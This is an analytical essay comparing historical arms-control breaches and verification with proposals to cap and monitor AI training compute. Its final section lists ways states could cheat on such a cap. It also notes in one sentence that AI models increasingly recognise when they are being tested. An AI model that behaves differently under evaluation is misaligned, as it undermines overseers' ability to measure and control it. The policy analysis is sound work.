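American military measures probably had little to do with the decision, because none was aimed specifically at the radar. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, citing Soviet violations in general, and the Soviet Union kept building the radar. The Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The State Department objected, and Reagan never made the declaration.

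Even the diplomatic threats were inconsistent. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements essential for future ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The threat to withhold START, the planned treaty on long-range missiles, mattered more. In August 1988 the United States said it could not conclude START while the radar existed. Gorbachev wanted the treaty, better relations with the West and lower military spending. After he agreed to dismantle the radar, the United States quietly relaxed its condition and asked only for reasonable progress before it signed.

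Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to American persistence, though they accept that the Soviet Union might have resisted longer under another leader. Podvig and Woolf put more weight on both governments' wish to protect arms control. They also note that the two sides agreed on the basic facts, because anyone could see where the radar was and which way it faced. These explanations are compatible, since American persistence kept the issue on the agenda until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted something only the United States could give him.

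The Soviet Union may also have lost little by giving up the radar. The CIA concluded in 1986 that it filled the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Some Pentagon officials thought its position was ideal for directing a nationwide missile defence, but Podvig and Woolf consider it unsuitable for that role. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 largely agreed with the sceptics. The Soviet government continued to deny its germ-weapons programme after admitting the radar breach, despite repeated protests from Washington and London. The pressure that worked at Krasnoyarsk was not enough to end the germ-weapons programme, which was easier to hide and which powerful institutions wanted to continue.

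### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect any site at any time, and economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

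Iraq's first declarations were false. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Over the following years, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. In 1996 inspectors oversaw the demolition of Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ-weapons factory.

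Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War, which also removed much of the evidence that they were gone. Inspectors could not account for large quantities of munitions and chemical agents, or tell whether the gaps meant hidden stocks or missing records.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. American officials concluded that it still had weapons to hide. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used inspections to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The security service that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his protection.

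The evidence for this motive is good. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime, and almost all the blocked visits involved palaces or security sites. But it was probably not the only motive. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam planned to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. Before 1995, Iraq really had been hiding forbidden programmes, and its conduct looked much the same to outsiders after the reason for it changed.

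Support for enforcement weakened, as Iklé would have expected, and after a few years several Security Council members wanted to resume normal trade with Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi targets in response to Iraq's obstruction of inspections. Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors resume the search for almost four years.

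Without inspectors, American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, based almost entirely on its past behaviour. Because Iraq had been so good at concealment, a lack of evidence did not reassure them. In 2001, Roberts had likewise described the Iraqi programmes as a real and substantial threat. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found that virtually all the weapons were gone.

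Iklé had worried that injured states would do too little about a proven breach. The response to Iraq was the most severe of the four, but it came years after Iraq had got rid of the weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. Their claim is plausible but too confident, because the US government wanted Saddam gone, and so he had reason to doubt that even perfect compliance would bring him the promised reward.

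### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty forbids all but five of its members to make nuclear weapons, and it requires the members under this ban to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. North Korea did not accept inspections until 1992, after the United States decided to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

North Korea then declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could check this because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium. The chemical process that extracts plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the extraction took place.

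Samples from Yongbyon, the main North Korean nuclear site, suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times in different years, and probably more of it than it admitted. American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

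The inspectors detected the false declaration within about a year, much sooner than anyone proved the Soviet germ-weapons programme. But other governments had few good responses. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, which could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. It also sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of its past plutonium production.

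In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactor and plutonium plant under inspection in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. It could wait years before fully accounting for its earlier plutonium production. Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought sanctions had helped lead North Korea to agree.

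Critics correctly objected that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing something it had already promised not to do, and the payments may have encouraged North Korea to expect more. But North Korea extracted no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and none of the available threats was sure to achieve that.

During the freeze, North Korea secretly worked on uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day because it had already given the rest in 1993. The treaty permits withdrawal, but leaving did not excuse the earlier breaches, and other governments still dispute whether North Korea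 followed the exit procedure.

In September 2005 North Korea agreed to another exchange of disarmament for aid, this time with five other countries. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006 and pulled out of the talks in April 2009. The Security Council repeatedly ordered it to stop, but its leaders believed their survival was at stake and accepted the sanctions. North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017, was powerful enough to make its claim to have a hydrogen bomb credible.

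### Two readings of the record

Koch and colleagues conclude that deterring a determined cheat is difficult and perhaps nearly impossible. They think the threat of force may be the most effective way to bring states back into compliance if they are authoritarian or signed under duress. They question whether the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the two SALT agreements brought the United States significant security benefits, and they would change Reagan's motto "trust but verify" to "verify but still don't trust". An essay published by the Hoover Institution is even harsher, describing the history of arms control agreements as a history of violations.

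Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could seem skewed because every case involves cheating, but they answer that agreements nobody ever violated are very rare. That does not settle whether the violations mattered, since a treaty may successfully limit thousands of weapons even though one party breaks a rule about a radar.

Podvig and Woolf argue that some of the treaties hardly changed the forces that either side had or planned, so exceeding the limits would probably have brought little military advantage. The treaties' commissions also settled many technical problems. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the physicist Allan Krass considered timely detection of militarily significant violations the only workable standard. He also thought that arguments about verification were often really about whether to have arms control at all.

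This more favourable reading fits the Krasnoyarsk radar well, since the United States had years to respond before it could matter, but it fits North Korea badly, because a country's first few bombs change the military situation at once. German rearmament falls between the two. Each breach in the 1920s could seem insignificant, and by the time the combined effect was obvious, the Allies no longer had inspectors or the will to act.

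### How long discovery and response took

The table covers the main breaches for which the evidence is reasonably strong. It leaves out the Soviet tests that the United States claimed exceeded 150 kilotons and the alleged Chinese test of 2020, because nobody has established that either was a breach.

| Breach | Start | First suspicion | Firm knowledge | Public accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
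| German rearmament | 1920 | 1920 | 1920 to 1924, through inspections | 1920 | Inspectors left in 1927; open repudiation in 1935 |
| *Gorizia*, Italy | 1930 to 1931, during construction | Unclear | August 1936 | None | Limits expired four months later |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | March 1975 | 1970s | October 1989 | January 1984 | Admission in 1992; military laboratories still closed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | July 1983 | January 1984 | Admission in 1989, then dismantling |
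| Iraqi weapons programmes | April 1991 | 1991 | 1991 (nuclear); 1995 (biological) | 1991 | Most weapons destroyed; invasion in 2003 |
| North Korean plutonium | 1992, with a false declaration | 1992 | Early 1993 | 1993 | Freeze from 1994 to 2002; bomb test in 2006 |
| North Korean uranium | Late 1990s | Late 1990s | 2002, but disputed until 2010 | October 2002 | Collapse of the 1994 deal; withdrawal in 2003 |
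| 9M729 missile, Russia | 2008, according to US officials | 2011 | By 2014, in the US view | July 2014 | US withdrawal in 2019 |

Early discovery did not guarantee a quick remedy. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar within about two years of the start of construction, but needed six more to get the Soviet Union to give it up. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration even faster, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb 13 years later.

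The dates are less certain than they look. "Firm knowledge" means that the evidence convinced the government or inspectors concerned, though not always anyone else. Governments may also have suspected a breach years before they said so. Outsiders can date the start of the Soviet germ-weapons breach mainly because insiders defected and the Soviet Union collapsed.

The most important omission is any breach that nobody found. Leaving these out makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a secret programme has a 5% chance of discovery each year, so that discovery takes 20 years on average. After 20 years, about 36% of such programmes would still be secret, and those already discovered would have taken only about nine years on average. A historian who studied only the discovered programmes would conclude that detection was more than twice as fast as it was.

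The table also cannot include governments that considered cheating but decided against it because they feared the response. Such decisions would be evidence against Iklé's pessimism, but they rarely become public, and outsiders cannot distinguish these governments from ones that never seriously considered cheating.

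## What separated the limits that held from those that failed

A list of discovered breaches cannot explain why some arms limits hold, because it leaves out the agreements that states kept and those they never managed to sign. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study every kind of weapon that states have used since the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone limited it, and argue that a weapon's overlap with civilian technology affects which limits states can agree on.

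### Two measures of dual-use technology

Distinguishability, one of Vaynman and Volpe's two measures of the overlap between military and civilian technology, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether engineers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how long it takes to convert the civilian version. A pickup truck scores low because a militia can quickly mount a machine gun on it and hide the gun again. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch a breach.

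Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns about the nuclear programme and little else, but an inspector at a shipyard may see other warships under construction. High integration therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies as high or low on each measure. Five changed enough over time to need two entries, making 29 cases.

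| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles to a limit (2 cases, including intercontinental missiles since 1970) | Limits possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors (16 cases, including warships) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Limits possible with close inspection (6 cases, including fissile material) | "Dead zone": states need close inspection but cannot safely allow it (5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953) |

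Fissile material fits the theory well. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and the CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a large civilian programme would need little more investment to start a weapons programme. Governments therefore wanted inspectors inside the plants, and they could accept inspections because the plants are separate from other forces and industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military danger.

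Intercontinental missiles became easier to limit around 1970. In 1962 American intelligence had reported that the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space and military programmes, so a limit on missiles would have required inspecting space launches too. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this removed an obstacle that had helped defeat the American freeze proposal of 1964. But by the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites had also improved and the two sides' forces were more evenly matched, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which change mattered most.

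Vaynman and Volpe conclude that intelligence services could check whether ships met the treaty limits, because warships are easy to tell from civilian ships. But naval attachés who could recognise a cruiser could not tell whether it weighed 10,000 or 11,700 tons. The theory misses this problem because distinguishability compares military with civilian equipment, and states cheated on the naval treaties by building illegal versions of legal warships. Missiles posed a similar problem, since a satellite could tell a missile silo from a space launch pad but could not count the warheads inside the silo.

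Biotechnology is in the dead zone, yet states agreed to ban biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as moderate support for their theory, because the ban has no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it. Chemical weapons are harder for the theory to explain, because they also score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to chemical firms having fewer secrets to lose than biotechnology firms, since they used mature processes and were already heavily regulated.

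That may help explain why the biological inspection protocol failed in 2001, but not why the original 1972 treaty lacked inspections, because the technique that launched the genetic engineering industry dates from 1973. Someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted which of the two treaties would get inspectors.

### Space weapons before and after 1970

Space technology provides a more detailed test because it moved from the easiest part of the grid to the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites were expensive and did only a few jobs. Spy satellites usually orbited over the poles so that they could cover the whole earth as it turned. The United States launched its spy satellites from California and NASA's more visible missions from Florida. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst wrote that an informed reader could usually tell what kind of spacecraft the Soviet Union had launched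 by reading what it published.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. American officials considered inspecting launches but decided against it, partly because the Soviet Union might then have demanded to inspect American spy satellites. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat. A missile on the ground could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively, and a bomb in orbit would be useful mainly for frightening an opponent, which would require revealing it. Countermeasures might hide a single weapon, but officials expected to detect any deployment large enough to upset the military balance. As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

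During the 1970s spacecraft became much more versatile. A craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the American space shuttle would drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow or attack Soviet satellites. Armed forces also began using satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for communications, shipping and surveying.

In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which U.S. officials considered civilian, and the Americans worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. The talks ended without agreement in 1979. The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals and told Congress in 1984 that giving Soviet inspectors access to American spacecraft could expose military secrets and harm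 civilian uses of space. Further talks failed in the late 1980s, although the two governments were then working out detailed inspections for missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe reject the usual explanation that worsening relations prevented an agreement. The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two countries still signed SALT II in June of that year. This is a good argument, but the agreements of 1967 and the proposals of 1978 concerned different weapons. Neither superpower had much use for nuclear bombs in orbit, whereas the Soviet Union was already testing anti-satellite weapons and the United States tested its own in 1985. The Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, so it may have cited the difficulty of verification partly as an excuse.

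The talks failed, but no unrestrained race followed. Lamberth and Scharre cite anti-satellite weapons as a case of tacit restraint, in which both superpowers held back from deployment even though no agreement required it. States may therefore be able to limit themselves in the dead zone even when they cannot negotiate a treaty.

### What the 29 cases can support

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves and then judged how well each outcome supported their theory. They published their reasoning for every case, so others can challenge it.

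They leave out components such as semiconductors, mainly because they are studying weapons. They add that nobody has seriously considered limiting most such technologies, so counting them would exaggerate the support for a dead zone. But the same objection applies to the pickup trucks in their sample. They count the fact that no treaty has ever limited ordinary motor vehicles as strong support, but they cite no negotiation that failed. Without trucks, the evidence that the dead zone prevents agreements comes from space, drones and cyber weapons, since a treaty on biological weapons is in force.

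The theory also explains only whether states can agree on a limit, not whether they keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as strong support for it because members accepted inspections, even though Iraq and North Korea broke the treaty.

### Military value, horror and clear rules

In Lamberth and Scharre's view, governments decide whether they want a limit by weighing a weapon's military value against the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians or the instability it creates. The two then ask whether the limit is practical, meaning that its rule is clear, states can obey it and see others obeying it, and only a few countries need to consent.

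*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier report by the same two researchers for the think tank CNAS, calls military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. States have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are more horrible. Low military value does not fully explain this, because gas is still useful in battle. Even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Most states have decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

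Clear rules matter because each side must be able to recognise a violation. A rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances is also easy to break by accident. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. This restraint ended after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

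Much of this evidence concerns the use of weapons in war, where commanders have to decide quickly. Complicated rules have often worked in peacetime. The American and Soviet missile treaties contained long definitions and counting rules, which CNAS thinks were workable because only two countries had to agree and they were not at war with each other. A clear rule is therefore probably less important for a limit on building weapons than for one on using them.

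Which factors matter also depends on what counts as success. Lamberth and Scharre count the complete ban on biological weapons as a success, and they accept that a successful agreement can have some violators. The Biological Weapons Convention has worked if judged by the number of countries that apparently have no such weapons, but it failed for almost two decades if judged by the size of the Soviet arsenal.

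### A counterexample for each explanation

Historians and political scientists usually attribute the survival of arms limits to good verification, the low military value of the restricted weapons, shared interests or an even balance of power. Each explanation fits only some cases.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good verification | New START: both sides met its limits while inspections continued | Versailles: Germany rearmed despite inspectors with access to any site |
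| Low military value | Nuclear weapons in orbit: no known breach | Biological weapons: the United States saw little use for them, but the Soviet Union built a huge arsenal |
| Shared interest | SALT I: both sides wanted to contain an expensive race | Anti-satellite weapons: both sides saw the danger of a race but signed no treaty |
| Balance of power | SALT I: signed when launcher numbers were roughly equal | Washington Naval Treaty: unequal limits on battleship numbers lasted 14 years |

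Inspections vary too much for their existence alone to explain which limits held. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, distinguishes agreements by how many kinds of inspection they allow, how much inspectors can see, who carries out the visits, and whether visits are automatic or must be requested. The Allied inspectors in Germany had very broad access, but many of the country's roughly 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors often could not distinguish general machinery from special equipment such as lathes for gun barrels. The arms company Rheinmetall developed artillery while pretending to work on railways.

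The centre's database also supplied the 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues analysed. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to the end of a period when rivals felt highly vulnerable but trusted each other enough to cooperate. That fits the end of the Cold War, but the figures count only new agreements, so they don't show how much inspection was taking place. For example, the warhead treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002 had no verification rules of its own, but inspectors were still visiting missile bases under START I.

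Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight, nearly 40% of their sample, as fragile. Yet the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has survived without satellite inspections. The INF Treaty had inspections for 13 years and collapsed 18 years after they ended. States may simply leave out oversight when they see little danger of cheating.

Low military value is hard to judge in advance. American officials expected little Soviet cheating on biological weapons because they had concluded the weapons were not very useful, but Soviet leaders disagreed. A historian may also call a weapon useless because states gave it up, which makes the explanation circular. Limits on valuable weapons can also hold. SALT I and New START limited the most powerful weapons either side had, though they left each side with enough to destroy the other.

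Shared interest is also easy to infer from the outcome, because an observer can always say that two states that signed and complied must both have benefited. Iraq is a useful test because it did not want to disarm in 1991. It still gave up most of its forbidden weapons under sanctions and inspection, so outside pressure can sometimes replace a shared interest, at least for a while.

Equal limits may make an agreement easier to accept, since neither side has to admit inferiority. Japan's resentment of its smaller naval allowance helped end the Washington Treaty. New START set the same limits for the United States and Russia, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and other disputes that had little to do with the number of missiles.

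These counterexamples make more sense if one condition can partly make up for another. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, for example, the monitoring a limit needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A government that judged limits by their inspections alone would get both cases wrong. Weak monitoring was enough for the limit on bombs in orbit because putting them there offered so little advantage, while North Korea wanted a bomb badly enough that even early discovery did not stop it.

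### Selection effects and undetected cheating

Even perfect compliance may show only that states agreed to do what they already intended. The United States had given up biological weapons before it signed the ban on them, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it. To measure a treaty's effect, a historian would have to know what its members would have built without it.

According to Wan and colleagues, supporters of a ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, avoided the vetoes that had blocked earlier talks by agreeing on the goal in advance, setting a two-year deadline and allowing decisions by vote. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions. Good compliance among the signatories would be little evidence that the treaty could restrain the countries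 that most value the weapon. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has nevertheless damaged the reputation of those that use cluster munitions.

Signing a treaty does not always fully bind a state. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examines the gap between signature and ratification. The United States signed the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, but never ratified it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature. A study limited to ratified treaties would miss such cases and overstate governments' willingness to accept limits.

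Selection also distorts comparisons between agreements with and without inspections. Suppose states sign 100 easy agreements without inspections and 100 difficult ones with them. Suppose also that inspections halve the number of violations in the difficult group but make them much easier to discover.

| | Easy agreements, no inspections | Difficult agreements, with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Violated if there were no inspections | 10 | 60 |
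| Actually violated | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of discovering a violation | 30% | 90% |
| Violations in the historical record | 3 | 27 |

The inspections had prevented 30 violations, but a historian would find nine times as many violations under the inspected agreements and might conclude that inspections provoke cheating. The 1968 study that linked elaborate inspections with more violations could contain this mistake.

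Judgments about whether a treaty held can also change as violations come to light. In 1978 the Biological Weapons Convention had no proven breach, although the Soviet Union had been violating it for three years. Kaplow points out in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that few discovered violations may mean either that few states cheat or that monitoring is poor.

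Kaplow argues that governments also rely on this imperfect record. A state that complies on the condition that others do is more likely to keep complying if the record looks clean, and more likely to cheat if it learns of violations. Kaplow found strong support for this effect in data on violations of nuclear non-proliferation commitments. A government that wants to save an agreement therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a breach, as Britain did after examining *Gorizia*, and its silence makes the historical record overstate compliance.

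## What the record suggests about measuring and monitoring an AI ceiling

The naval powers wanted to limit fighting strength, but their treaties limited tonnage and gun size because those could be measured. Most proposals for an AI capability ceiling also use a substitute, training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). They would cap it and monitor the chips that perform the calculations. No government has yet accepted such a cap, so the evidence about how it would work comes from proposed designs and comparisons with older treaties.

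### Why the proposals count calculations

Developers usually pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then use reinforcement learning to reward good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Anyone with access to the finished model can test it, but a poor result does not prove that it lacks an ability. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also found measurement getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

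Tests also come late. Daley notes that monitors get no warning if they discover a forbidden model only after its developer has trained and copied it.

Training compute is easier to estimate, and monitors can do so during a run. They multiply the number of chips by the calculations each performs per second and by the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations. A cluster of that size is an industrial installation that needs a lot of power, cooling and fast connections between its chips. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so monitors could also count them at the manufacturers.

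Similarly, nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Unlike chips, these materials also emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to trace.

Even supporters of compute limits regard them as a stopgap. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart would prefer a rule that required a convincing argument that a system is safe before anyone built it. They analyse a limit on pretraining compute instead because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for such a rule, and because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to its risk.

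### A unit that buys more each year

Between 1922 and 1936, naval designers found ways to build more capable ships within the same tonnage, for example by welding hulls. But they soon reached physical limits, as Japan's overloaded cruisers show. AI developers have made much larger efficiency gains. Better training methods let them get the same result with fewer calculations, so a fixed cap on calculations permits more capable models every year.

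Suppose that efficiency triples each year. After one year, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken three times as many calculations at the start. After two years, it achieves what would have taken nine (3 × 3) times as many. In general, after t years, a cap of C calculations is equivalent to C × g^t calculations at the start, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The same arithmetic shows how many chips a developer would need to repeat a run that originally took 10,000, using the same kind of chip for the same length of time.

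| Yearly gain in efficiency | A run at the cap after two years equals a starting run of | Chips needed for the original result after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times the size | 2,500 | 625 |
| 3 times | 9 times the size | 1,100 | 120 |
| 6 times | 36 times the size | 280 | 8 |

The cap would still slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, the effective size of a run would grow 225-fold in two years without a cap, compared with ninefold under one.

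The same report puts past efficiency gains at two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Its margin of error runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times, close to the report's range, so it may well come from the same study and not be independent support. Another estimate, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, is 3.2 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8.

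A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7 times a year, with its own finding that the gain for very small training runs could be only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. Nearly all of the measured gain at large scale came from two changes, a new model design and a better balance between model size and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much models trained with similar amounts of compute improved each year, and its highest figure is 16 times its lowest.

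If the largest efficiency gains appear only in very large runs, a cap might slow progress in efficiency as well as growth in size, and the last column of the table would understate how many chips a developer would need. But negotiators could not count on this, because one unexpected discovery could undo years of adjustment.

The naval treaties had an escalator clause that let parties raise the limits. A compute treaty would need a way to lower its limit as methods improved, which is harder to agree on because every party would have to give something up. Lowering the limit would also make monitoring harder, since inspectors would have to account for ever smaller clusters.

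### The jump in pretraining progress in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that developers' progress can speed up suddenly. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures that METR published two days later, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster.

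Whether a compute cap would have prevented this depends on the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a cap could have stopped the larger runs but not the research. The loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed. They may also be less precise than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, but doubts that the sudden change is an artefact of measurement.

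Pachocki proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. This would solve the efficiency problem, because a limit on loss applies however few calculations a developer needs to reach it. But nobody can observe loss from outside a data centre, so inspectors would need access to the model and a suitable test.

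They would also need a definition as careful as the one for standard displacement. Models process text in small pieces, and loss is usually an average per piece. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss and would make them look closer to a limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct.

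Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to read the developer's training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as a first standard for companies, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

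### Gains that a training limit misses

Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a drawback that Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

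A cap on total training compute could include reinforcement learning, but it would miss the computing a model does when someone uses it. Models often give better answers when given more computing time, and Daley points out that this can add capabilities without another training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

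The missile freeze of 1972 did not limit warheads. A training cap would leave a similar gap, because a state could run a permitted model for longer, or run many more copies, without breaking the rule. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover the use of models too. But monitors would then have to find every running copy, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

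### The four ways of cheating under a compute cap

The methods that states used against earlier limits all have counterparts here.

| Method | Earlier case | Counterpart under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| False figures | *Bismarck*, declared at 35,000 tons | A state declares fewer chips or calculations than it uses |
| Forbidden work inside permitted work | Biopreparat | A forbidden training run shares a data centre with commercial work |
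| Use of measurement error | Possible tests just above 150 kilotons | A run exceeds the cap by less than monitors can measure |
| Disguised tests | The 9M729 missile | Several training runs look legal separately but contribute to one forbidden model |

Scher and Thiergart suggest using compute accounting to deal with hidden training runs. A data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check enough of it to show that the unchecked time was too short for a violation. Suppose a data centre can do as much work in a year as 20 training runs at the cap, and inspectors can account for 95% of it. The other 5% is enough for one whole run. Larger data centres would therefore need more precise accounts.

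Inspectors would also have to add up the gaps at different sites. If ten data centres each had unexplained computing work equal to a fifth of a forbidden training run, none of them could have broken the cap alone, but together they could have carried out two such runs. Developers are getting better at spreading training across distant clusters, so Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to watch even fairly small ones. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

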